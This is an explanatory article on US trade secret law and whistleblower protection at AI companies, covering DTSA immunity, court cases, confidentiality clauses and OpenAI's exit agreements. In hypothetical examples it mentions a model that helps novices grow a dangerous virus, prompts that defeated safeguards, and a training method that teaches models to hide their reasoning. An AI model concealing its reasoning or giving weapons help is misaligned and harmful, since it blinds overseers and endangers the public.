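# Trade secrets and whistleblowing at AI companies: what employees may disclose, to whom, and how the secrets are protected

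## What do AI companies keep secret, and why does whistleblowing threaten it?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies that develop advanced AI have many, including the numbers that make up a trained model, the methods for training it and the designs of the computing systems it runs on. A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. At an AI company, documents that contain evidence of a danger often contain trade secrets too. For example, a report on a failed safety test may describe an unreleased model and how engineers trained it. What an employee may disclose, and to whom, depends mostly on US law, especially the law of California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

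### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, written down or not, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, splits this into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy. Facts that an employee memorised at work can also be trade secrets, but general skills and abilities are not.

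Until 2016, the statute protected information only if it was valuable because "the public" did not generally know it. Congress then replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. The new test is more sensible for AI, since a rival laboratory could use a recipe for mixing training data but most of the public could not.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, are the clearest example of a trade secret at an AI company. Anyone who has them can run the model. RAND, a US research organisation, called them the crown jewels of a developer's work in 2024 because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says that unpublished weights and proprietary training methods clearly meet the definition of a trade secret,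 and that the hard question is whether outputs available through a public interface can be secret at all. Weights that a company releases to everyone, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, are no longer secret.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing, training or running AI models, and training code contains many of them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method can use it on several generations of models, whereas a stolen weight file provides only one model.

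Data mixtures, meaning the choice and proportions of training material, can also be trade secrets. The individual web pages may be public while the selection is not, and the statute expressly covers compilations. Infrastructure designs qualify as well. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages about the company's AI computing systems. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

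Companies could patent some of this, but a patent would require them to publish it. According to Written Description (2025), a patent law blog, the main reason to prefer secrecy for code, training data, model architecture and weights is that they are easy to keep secret.

Unpublished test results and incident reports are harder to classify, and they are what a whistleblower is most likely to hold. Some test results have obvious competitive value. For example, a rival who learned that a company had spent months on a training method that failed could skip the experiment. But a competitor can build very little with a result showing that a model gives effective help to someone building a biological weapon. Disclosing that result might lose the company customers or prompt a regulator to act, but the loss would come from embarrassment, which on the natural reading of the statute is not enough to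 make the result a trade secret. The company's lawyers can still argue that a rival could use the result in its sales pitch and so "obtain economic value from the disclosure", and the statute's wording does not clearly rule that out.

A single document usually contains both trade secrets and facts that are mainly embarrassing to the company. In a test report, the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards and the description of its architecture have a much better claim to secrecy than the fact that the model failed. In an incident report, the news that an intruder reached the company's servers is mostly embarrassing, but the network diagram in the annex is valuable to competitors and future intruders. Trade secret status therefore applies to particular pieces of information, not to whole files, regardless of how the company labels them.

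### Four claims an employer can bring

An employee who discloses something merely embarrassing can still be sued, because the employer may have claims outside trade secret law.

That claim, misappropriation, covers acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and disclosing or using one without consent after learning it under a duty of secrecy. The second form applies even to employees who were authorized to see the material. The owner can sue for damages and a court order under federal and state law, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum for each count of trade secret theft as ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and for each count of economic espionage as fifteen years and $5 million. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the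 theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point, but upheld his seven theft convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's case is less relevant to whistleblowers than its prominence suggests, because he moved Google's files to a personal account while setting up his own AI company in China. The theft statute (18 U.S.C. § 1832) requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which a person who gives a document to a safety regulator ordinarily lacks. Civil misappropriation has no equivalent requirement, so a lawsuit is a more realistic threat than prosecution, and AI companies have become quick to sue. Law360's *In AI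 Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes companies turning to such suits against competitors and former employees. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. By October, OpenAI was alleging in the same court that one of its former employees had taken files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

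Breach of contract is the broadest claim. In a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), an employee promises not to disclose company information, which can include facts that no court would call a trade secret. The exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024 went further and would have barred departing staff from criticising the company, even using only public facts.

A company normally owns the copyright in what its employees write for work, so an employee who copies an internal report may infringe that copyright unless the copying is fair use. Because copyright protects wording rather than facts, an employee who describes the report's contents in their own words does not infringe, but may still breach a contract or reveal a trade secret.

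The fourth claim is unauthorised computer access. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not violate it merely by opening files for an improper purpose if his account permits him to open them. An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to reach a restricted folder could still violate it. California's computer crime statute (Penal Code § 502) is broader and can apply to someone who had permission to log in but not to take the data.

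### Where a report can go

An employee can take a warning to someone inside the company, to a government body, or to the public, usually through a journalist. The main legal difference is how each affects the secret. Reporting to a manager or director who is already allowed to see the material keeps it secret. A regulator is outside the company but can receive the material in confidence, and it may have powers to investigate and impose penalties. Publication permanently ends trade secret protection, because information that anyone can read no longer meets the legal definition of a trade secret and a court cannot undo the disclosure.

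US law broadly follows these differences. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code § 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of leading AI companies. That section forbids retaliation against people who report violations of law internally or to a government agency. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity for certain confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. Neither law protects someone who gives a trade secret to a newspaper.

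Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a reasonable case for more openness than this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They conclude that transparency rules should often favour publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. For sensitive commercial information, though, they too prefer disclosure to the government, which they think carries little risk if the government can keep the material secure. Most whistleblowers seem to raise concerns inside their company first anyway. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the reporter says that his sources usually came to the media as a last resort, after raising the problem informally and then trying an official channel. This is one reporter's experience, and it doesn't include people who never contacted a reporter.

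### The case for disclosure and the case for secrecy

The argument for protecting insiders starts from how little outsiders can see of what AI companies do. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major AI developers scored an average of 31 per cent for transparency about measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for transparency about the effects of models after release. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argued that people harmed by discriminatory algorithms often cannot examine them because many are proprietary, and proposed whistleblowing as one remedy. Many of AI companies' safety promises are also voluntary. Transformer argues that insiders are probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether companies keep those promises, and that some dangers could arise while a model is still in use only inside the company.

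Some of these dangers can arise without anyone breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. A regulator that looks only for legal violations might never ask about it.

The Institute for Law & AI, however, describes the risks of a statute that protected every disclosure about advanced models. A company that wanted a competitor's weights could hire an employee with access to them, who could hand them over and claim protection as a whistleblower. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, since their rivals would soon have any breakthrough too. A protected disclosure could also endanger the public by showing criminals or foreign governments how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

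This is a strong argument against protecting disclosures regardless of who receives them, but a much weaker one against protecting confidential reports to a government agency, because a competitor gains nothing from such a report unless the agency leaks it.

The point about investment is also somewhat overstated, since a good deal of know-how already moves between AI companies lawfully. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI for trade secret theft after losing staff to it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed it again, without leave to amend, and held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging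 theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Since employees already take their experience with them when they leave, an overbroad whistleblower law mainly threatens the protection of weights, code and specific unpublished methods.

In discussing dangerous capabilities, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods that people apply after a model's main training. These methods are cheap and could let a small team strengthen a publicly available model without paying to train one. They also say it is highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI does more harm than good. The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for narrow material, such as working instructions for getting weapons advice out of a model.

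Model weights get most of the attention in this debate, but they are probably the easier case, because a whistleblower can say that a model is dangerous, and describe the test that showed it, without sharing the weights. Algorithmic secrets are harder to keep out of a disclosure, because some of them fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call. An employee who wants to warn that a new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning would probably have to reveal at least part of the method to explain the problem to an expert.

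### Keeping the job and avoiding the lawsuit

The law can protect such an employee in two distinct ways. Rules against retaliation mainly protect her job. If the company dismisses or demotes her because of a protected report, she can sue or complain to an agency and seek compensation or reinstatement. Immunity protects her from liability for the disclosure itself, so where it applies, the company cannot win damages from her for revealing the secret.

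An employee can have immunity from a trade secret lawsuit without protection from retaliation, or the reverse. Immunity under trade secret law does not give a dismissed engineer her job back. A statute may forbid the company to dismiss her but not address whether it can sue her over the training document she attached to her report. She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, which sometimes works, but she would normally have to show that the company sued because she reported, and the company will say it sued because she disclosed its secrets. Immunity would protect her from the lawsuit whatever the company's motive.

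The difference is greatest for people who have already left. They have no job to lose, so a rule against dismissal does little for them, but their duty to keep the company's secrets usually continues. Immunity from a trade secret suit also does not by itself block a suit for copyright infringement or unauthorised computer access.

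## When may an employee give a trade secret to the US government?

An employee may give a trade secret to a government official if she does so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she meets these conditions, neither her employer nor a prosecutor can hold her liable under trade secret law, but she can lose this immunity if she fails to meet any of them. Congress created the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

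### What the statute requires

Any "individual" can claim the immunity, including former employees and contractors, such as an outside specialist whom a developer hires to attack a model before release. An organisation is not an individual in the ordinary sense of the word, so a safety nonprofit that forwarded a leaked test report to an agency probably could not claim the immunity in its own name.

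The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. Until 2016, the federal criminal statute on trade secrets protected a report only if it went to a government body with legal authority over the suspected violation. Congress dropped that condition, which helps AI workers in particular because an engineer may not know whether misleading safety claims are a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. She keeps the immunity even if she picks the wrong one. The immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials, such as those at the European Commission or Britain's AI Security Institute.

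The employee can disclose the secret to a government official "directly or indirectly", for instance through her lawyer, but she must do so "in confidence". The statute does not define that phrase, but on a natural reading she must disclose the material on the understanding that the recipient will not publish it. A letter marked confidential to an agency's investigators would qualify, but testimony at an open hearing would not.

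The purpose test is harder to meet. The employee must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Because the violation need only be "suspected", she does not have to be right, and the text does not even require her suspicion to be reasonable. The violation also need not be a crime or a breach of federal law. But "solely" rules out any other purpose, so the immunity does not cover an engineer who sends her lawyer a training document partly to expose a fraud and partly to keep a copy for her next job.

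An individual is immune for disclosing a trade secret in a court document filed under seal, which means that the public may not see it. This immunity does not depend on her purpose in disclosing the secret. An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that she files every document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

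Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, which covers nearly everyone at today's AI companies. For wilful and malicious misappropriation, the U.S. Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) allows exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award, plus legal fees, but an employer that omitted the notice can recover neither from that employee in a federal suit. On a proven loss of $10 million, an employer that gave notice could therefore recover up to $30 million plus legal fees, while one that did not could recover only the $10 million. A federal court in Michigan enforced this penalty in *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps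 to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020), a guide for employers.

The penalty for leaving out the notice is weak. It does not affect an employer that never intends to sue, and its wording does not cover exemplary damages under state trade secret law. An employee has the immunity even if their contract never mentions it.

The immunity does not excuse conduct that other laws forbid, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An engineer who breaks into a restricted folder may be immune for giving an official the report she found there but still liable for the break-in. Courts rely mostly on other laws to decide how much she may copy from files she is allowed to open.

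### Why the law names officials and lawyers

The immunity closely follows a proposal by Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He set it out in a *California Law Review* article, *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, and summarised it in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), a few months before Congress acted.

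Menell was thinking of financial frauds such as the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals and Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which he believed officials could have stopped had they known what insiders knew. A growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking confidentiality agreements. Courts did recognise a limited privilege to disclose a trade secret in the public interest, but it depended on the kind of information, why the person disclosed it and how they had obtained it. An employee could not know in advance how a judge would weigh those factors. She would probably have to consult a lawyer, and showing the lawyer the documents might expose her to a further claim.

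Menell proposed that employees send secrets only through people who already have a duty to keep them. Federal officials face penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorisation, and lawyers must protect their clients' confidences and routinely handle sensitive commercial material. If a secret passes only between such people, the government learns of the violation but competitors do not learn the secret, so the owner should lose very little of its commercial value. A judge then does not need to weigh that loss against the public interest in each case. Congress could therefore replace the uncertain privilege with a fixed rule that an employee can follow without predicting the outcome of a lawsuit. Menell also proposed the notice requirement, so that employees would learn of the safe route from the same contract that might otherwise deter them from reporting.

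By this reasoning, a company has no claim against the whistleblower but still has its trade secret, provided that the recipients meet their duty to keep it confidential. This answers IPWatchdog's complaint, made on behalf of employers, that a whistleblower could reveal valuable secrets and leave the company with "no recourse".

It is less certain that lawyers and government officials can keep AI secrets safe than accounting records. Menell's argument relies on their legal duties, but a person can honour a duty of confidence and still have poor computer security. A law firm might keep a client's files on an ordinary office server. That is adequate for an audit memo but not for model weights, which a foreign intelligence service might try hard to steal. Section 1833(b) sets no security standard and no limit on how sensitive the material may be. An employee who gave her lawyer a complete set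 of weights to prove that a model is dangerous could meet every condition in the section and still put the weights at risk. When material goes to an agency, the risk depends largely on the agency's safeguards.

### How courts have applied the immunity

The practical value of the immunity depends on how early in a lawsuit an employee can use it. She can ask the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange evidence, but at that stage the judge must accept the facts in the employer's complaint as true. If the judge decides to wait for evidence, the employee may face months or years of legal bills even if she eventually wins.

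The first case to test this was *Unum Group v. Loftus*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts in 2016. According to the court, lawyers for the insurance company Unum interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director there, in September 2016 during an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Four days later, on a Sunday, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase, and he took more documents and a laptop over the following days. He gave the documents to his lawyer, who copied them and did not return them. Unum sued for trade secret misappropriation and for conversion (wrongfully keeping someone else's property).

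Loftus asked Judge Timothy Hillman to dismiss the case, arguing that he had disclosed the documents only to an attorney. Hillman refused because he treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to establish with facts, and he found too few facts in the complaint. Loftus had filed no whistleblower suit, and it was unclear which documents he had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them and what violation he suspected. Based on the conversion claim alone, Hillman also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies, state under oath whether anyone else had received them, and give them to no third party without the court's permission.

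In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell criticized the decision. He argued that Congress chose the word "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, and that under Hillman's approach any employer could force a whistleblower to defend a case by questioning his motives. Loftus's lawyer had in fact told Unum that the documents might bear on government inquiries, and that Loftus wanted advice on whether Unum was complying with a regulatory settlement. Menell proposed that once an employee swears that he disclosed documents only to officials or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a violation, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. He also objected that the order apparently stopped Loftus from giving the documents to the government, and gave Unum advance warning of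 a possible investigation. Whistleblowers normally approach the government before they file anything, and under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, they file their complaints in secret.

Menell's argument against the order is very strong, because a judge should not lightly forbid the one disclosure that Congress took special care to protect. His argument on the motion to dismiss is more debatable. Another part of section 1833 supports him by denying owners any federal claim over a disclosure that meets the conditions. But a judge still has to determine whether the disclosure met them, and Congress created no special procedure for doing so early. The sworn statement Menell proposes would be a sensible procedure, but the statute does not provide for it.

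The case ended without a final answer. The parties agreed to dismiss it in February 2017, less than three months after the ruling, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania applied the immunity in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Wendy Christian had sued the drug company Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after it fired her. During the exchange of evidence, she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had given to her lawyers, and Lannett countersued her for misappropriation. The judge threw out the federal trade secret claim at the first stage, as *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) reports. Despite the number of documents, the immunity covered the disclosure to her lawyers because it took place under a court order in a lawsuit about violations of law, and Lannett had offered no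 facts to suggest that she or her lawyers meant to show the documents to anyone but Lannett.

But the Christian case is a less helpful precedent for an AI whistleblower than the page count suggests. Christian had already filed a lawsuit, so the judge could see which violations she alleged. Lannett also complained that she had shown documents to her husband. That claim failed only because she had shown them to him in 2013, before the Act existed. An engineer who showed her husband a secret test report today would have no immunity for it, because a spouse is not an official and is usually not an attorney.

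In *Argos v. Young* (2019), the range of the documents counted against the employee. Christopher Young worked for Argos, a concrete company, and according to Argos he secretly printed and photographed its documents and recorded conversations. In 2013 he filed a lawsuit on the government's behalf alleging illegal price fixing. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take over the case, and his lawyer moved to drop it in 2016. Argos fired Young around then, he joined a competitor, and two years later Argos sued them both. Young claimed immunity because he had given the documents to his lawyer for the price-fixing case. The court refused to dismiss Argos's claim because Argos alleged that much of the material had nothing to do with price fixing.

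*Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), a comment on the ruling by the law firm Berman Fink Van Horn, says the ruling appears sound but warns that hardly any whistleblower could stop a case early if an employer can get past the immunity simply by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. Some courts before 2016 had required whistleblowers to show that they took only relevant material, and Menell had wanted to remove that burden. The word "solely" lets courts impose that burden again. An engineer who copies a whole project folder to prove that one test result was falsified gives her employer the same argument that Argos used.

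IPWatchdog counted four cases up to 2019. Christian was the only employee who established immunity at the outset, and the only one who had gone to court before her employer. IPWatchdog therefore advised companies to sue first, so that their version of the facts would control what the judge could consider. It also noted that the 2016 Act lets a court, in extraordinary circumstances, order the seizure of property without first hearing the person who holds it, to stop a secret from spreading. That person gets a hearing within seven days. An owner can also wait, as Argos did, because the Act allows three years to sue from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

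The most thorough ruling for a whistleblower so far is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. The companies sued first, but that did not help them. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with financial reporting law. In July 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. According to the companies, he took 57 files, some unrelated to his work, after Clearsulting had dismissed him.

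Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed the federal and state trade secret claims on the pleadings. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer said Pircio had shared the documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. Nothing else in the complaint contradicted the letter. The companies argued that later evidence might reveal other purposes, but Calabrese called that speculation. Even if Pircio's motives were not entirely pure, he wrote, that made no difference when nobody alleged a wider disclosure. On this reading, "solely" mainly concerns who received the documents. This is much better for employees than the approach in *Unum*, because a whistleblower can prove who received a file more easily than she can prove her motives.

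The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring one improperly. Calabrese rejected this for two reasons. First, the Act's definition of "improper means" lists theft, bribery and espionage, among other things, but not exceeding one's permitted access. Second, it would be odd to protect a whistleblower for handing over a secret but punish her for obtaining it. The first reason is weaker, because the definition begins with "includes", which normally introduces examples. Another judge could easily add unauthorised downloading to the list.

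Two months later, a federal judge in Ohio voiced concern that FirstEnergy's lawsuit against the whistleblower might have obstructed justice in the bribery investigation (Weiss 2021, *Ohio Judge Has "Grave Concern" FirstEnergy Obstructed Bribery Investigation*). An employer that sues someone who is helping investigators therefore risks being accused of obstruction.

The immunity covers only disclosure, so someone who reports to the government can still be liable for using the secret in other ways. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), which Calabrese discusses, a federal court in Utah accepted that the immunity covered giving material about suspected health care fraud to lawyers and the Justice Department, but not the alleged use of the same material to win patients and encourage malpractice suits. A researcher who reports her old laboratory to the SEC and then uses its training method at a new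 company would likewise not be immune for using the method.

These rulings all come from trial courts, and none binds a judge in San Francisco, where a case against an employee of a leading AI company would probably begin. Neither of the two from California granted immunity. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), according to IPWatchdog, the court refused to grant it on the pleadings to an employee who had taken a laptop and forwarded confidential information to her personal email. In *Softketeers v. Regal West* (2020), the court never analysed the immunity, because the other side conceded that the trade secret claim was adequate and the claim went ahead.

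### Contract claims and the job

Section 1833(b) protects an individual from liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law". Confidentiality agreements are enforceable under contract law, so, read literally, the section does not stop an employer from suing for breach of contract when it cannot sue for misappropriation over the same disclosure. Pircio's agreement, for instance, forbade him to reveal confidential information to anyone outside Clearsulting, and the clause that the court quoted made no exception for the SEC.

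There are good reasons to think Congress did not intend this result. Menell presented the safe harbour as an assurance that employees "do not violate their NDAs merely by consulting legal counsel" about a report. The notice rule also makes little sense otherwise, because an employer would have to tell employees in the contract that they may report to officials and could then sue them under that contract for doing so. However, Congress wrote "trade secret law" when it could have written "any law". The U.S. Code also states that the immunity does not limit liability for acts the law otherwise prohibits, except as it expressly provides.

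The order in *Pircio* favours the employee. Calabrese also dismissed Clearsulting's contract claim, except for any breaches unrelated to the Defend Trade Secrets Act or the federal computer crime statute. But he dismissed what was left of the case without prejudice, so the companies could bring those claims again in a state court. Section 1833(b) alone may therefore not defeat a contract claim. An employee's stronger protection probably comes from the separate rules that stop companies from using contracts to prevent reports to the government.

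Claims over physical documents and computer access can also survive. Unum won its order on its conversion claim without showing that it was likely to win on trade secrets. Menell thought the conversion claim should have been dismissed along with the federal claims, since it was in federal court only because of them. But as Hillman pointed out, a federal judge has discretion to keep such a claim, and Unum could have taken it to a state court anyway. In *Bodor*, the claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act survived, but that was before the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren*.

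Section 1833(b) does not prohibit an employer from dismissing someone for a fully immune disclosure. It lets an employee who sues for retaliation use the secret as evidence, but the right to sue has to come from another law. Pircio, for example, relied on Ohio's whistleblower statute and Ohio public policy when he countersued Clearsulting over his dismissal.

### A dangerous release that breaks no law

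Menell designed the immunity for insiders who know that somebody is breaking the law by committing fraud. Employees of AI companies may know of something that is dangerous but legal.

Suppose an AI developer tests a new model and finds that it gives a novice reliable help with growing a dangerous virus. The managers read the test report, decide that a competitor will soon offer something similar, and release the model anyway. No law that applies to them forbids the release, and they have said nothing false about the tests to customers, investors or any government body. An engineer on the testing team wants to give the full report to a federal official who works on biological weapons. The report contains the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards and describes an unpublished training method, so at least part of it is a trade secret.

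An employee who reports in confidence to a federal official that an AI release is dangerous meets most of the conditions for immunity under section 1833(b). But the report must also concern a suspected violation of law. If she believes that the release was legal, the immunity probably does not apply, however serious the danger is.

The other provisions do not help her either. She could disclose the secret in a sealed court filing without suspecting a violation, but only in a lawsuit or other proceeding, and she has no obvious claim to bring. The provision on retaliation suits covers only people who reported a suspected violation.

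She may be able to find a violation. Because the statute protects "investigating" as well as reporting, she could take the report to a lawyer to learn whether the company had broken any law. Her suspicion can be tentative, but it has to be genuine. If the sales team told a hospital that the model had passed its biological tests, for example, that could be a deceptive business practice. If the company is one of the largest developers, she should also check its conduct against SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires those developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A release that would only have broken a voluntary promise in 2024 could therefore violate state law today.

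If the lawyer concludes that the company broke no law, the employee can no longer easily claim to suspect a violation when she writes to the official. This gives employees who really want to report a danger an unfortunate incentive to allege lawbreaking. But if a court saw the allegation as a pretext, it could find that the employee did not act "solely" to report a violation.

An employee without immunity would not necessarily lose a lawsuit. Damages under the Act depend on the owner's actual loss, the wrongdoer's gain or a reasonable royalty, and a confidential report to one official should cause little loss and no gain. She could also invoke the older public interest privilege. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of the law, treats disclosures of information relevant to public health or safety as likely to qualify. But the privilege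 is the uncertain, case-by-case defence that Menell wanted to replace, and she would have to pay legal fees to find out whether it protected her.

Some newer AI whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers that break no law, but mainly from retaliation. The engineer in this example would be safer telling the official that the model failed its biological weapons test and leaving out the prompts and the training method. The failure is probably not a trade secret, though her confidentiality agreement may still cover it.

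## Can a confidentiality agreement stop an employee from reporting?

An engineer may break her confidentiality agreement without revealing a trade secret, for example by telling a federal official only that a model failed its biological weapons test. If she suspects a violation of law, a court will often refuse to enforce the agreement against her, and a federal rule bars companies from using such agreements to block reports to the SEC. Her position is much weaker if the danger she reports doesn't involve a violation of law. In both cases, she has to decide whether to report before a judge has reviewed the agreement.

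### How the clauses work

A confidentiality clause covers whatever the contract defines as confidential, and employers often define that term broadly. The investment firm D. E. Shaw's definition included anything learned on the job that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders knew it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P.* (2023). Under such a definition, evidence of wrongdoing is confidential because disclosing it could harm the firm. Employees usually accept the clause when they join, and it still binds them after they leave.

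A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, and can cover even true criticism based only on public facts. Companies usually ask departing employees to sign one in exchange for severance pay or as part of a settlement.

If an employee breaks either promise, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosures. Some contracts also let the company withhold money or take it back. This is often a stronger threat because the company can act without going to court, leaving the former employee to sue for the money.

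A confidentiality clause can deter employees from reporting even if a court would probably not enforce it. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in equity at stake and her lawyer puts the chance of losing it at one in ten. Her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees, and she would earn nothing by reporting to a safety official. The company may not intend this effect. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cautious company may adopt an agreement so broad that it also covers warnings to regulators.

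### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to her account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. She also reported, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign or who broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter gave people 60 days to sign, according to an extract on the blog of a reader named Hasnain.

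Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by working there for an agreed time. An ordinary severance deal offers a departing employee extra money in return for new promises, but OpenAI was threatening to take back vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from disclosing its confidential information.

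Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman and other senior executives had signed them, according to Gizmodo, though his signature does not prove that he had read the provision. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

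OpenAI told former employees on 23 May 2024 that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Under that commitment, Kokotajlo could keep his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing a majority of past employees from the clauses. According to the company's statement in Quartz, it did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

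Some former employees remained cautious even after that. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of them describes receiving a release but worrying that they still couldn't acknowledge the agreement. Although the company had already given up the agreement, this person said nothing in public until OpenAI's human resources department gave permission. Another signer recalled thinking that nobody could mean the clause to forbid true and reasonable statements, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. These accounts come from only two people.

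OpenAI's retreat also did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI could propose such terms again, and so could any other AI company.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was among the signers. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

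- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising such concerns.
- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can take these concerns to regulators and the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

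The signers asked for voluntary commitments because ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

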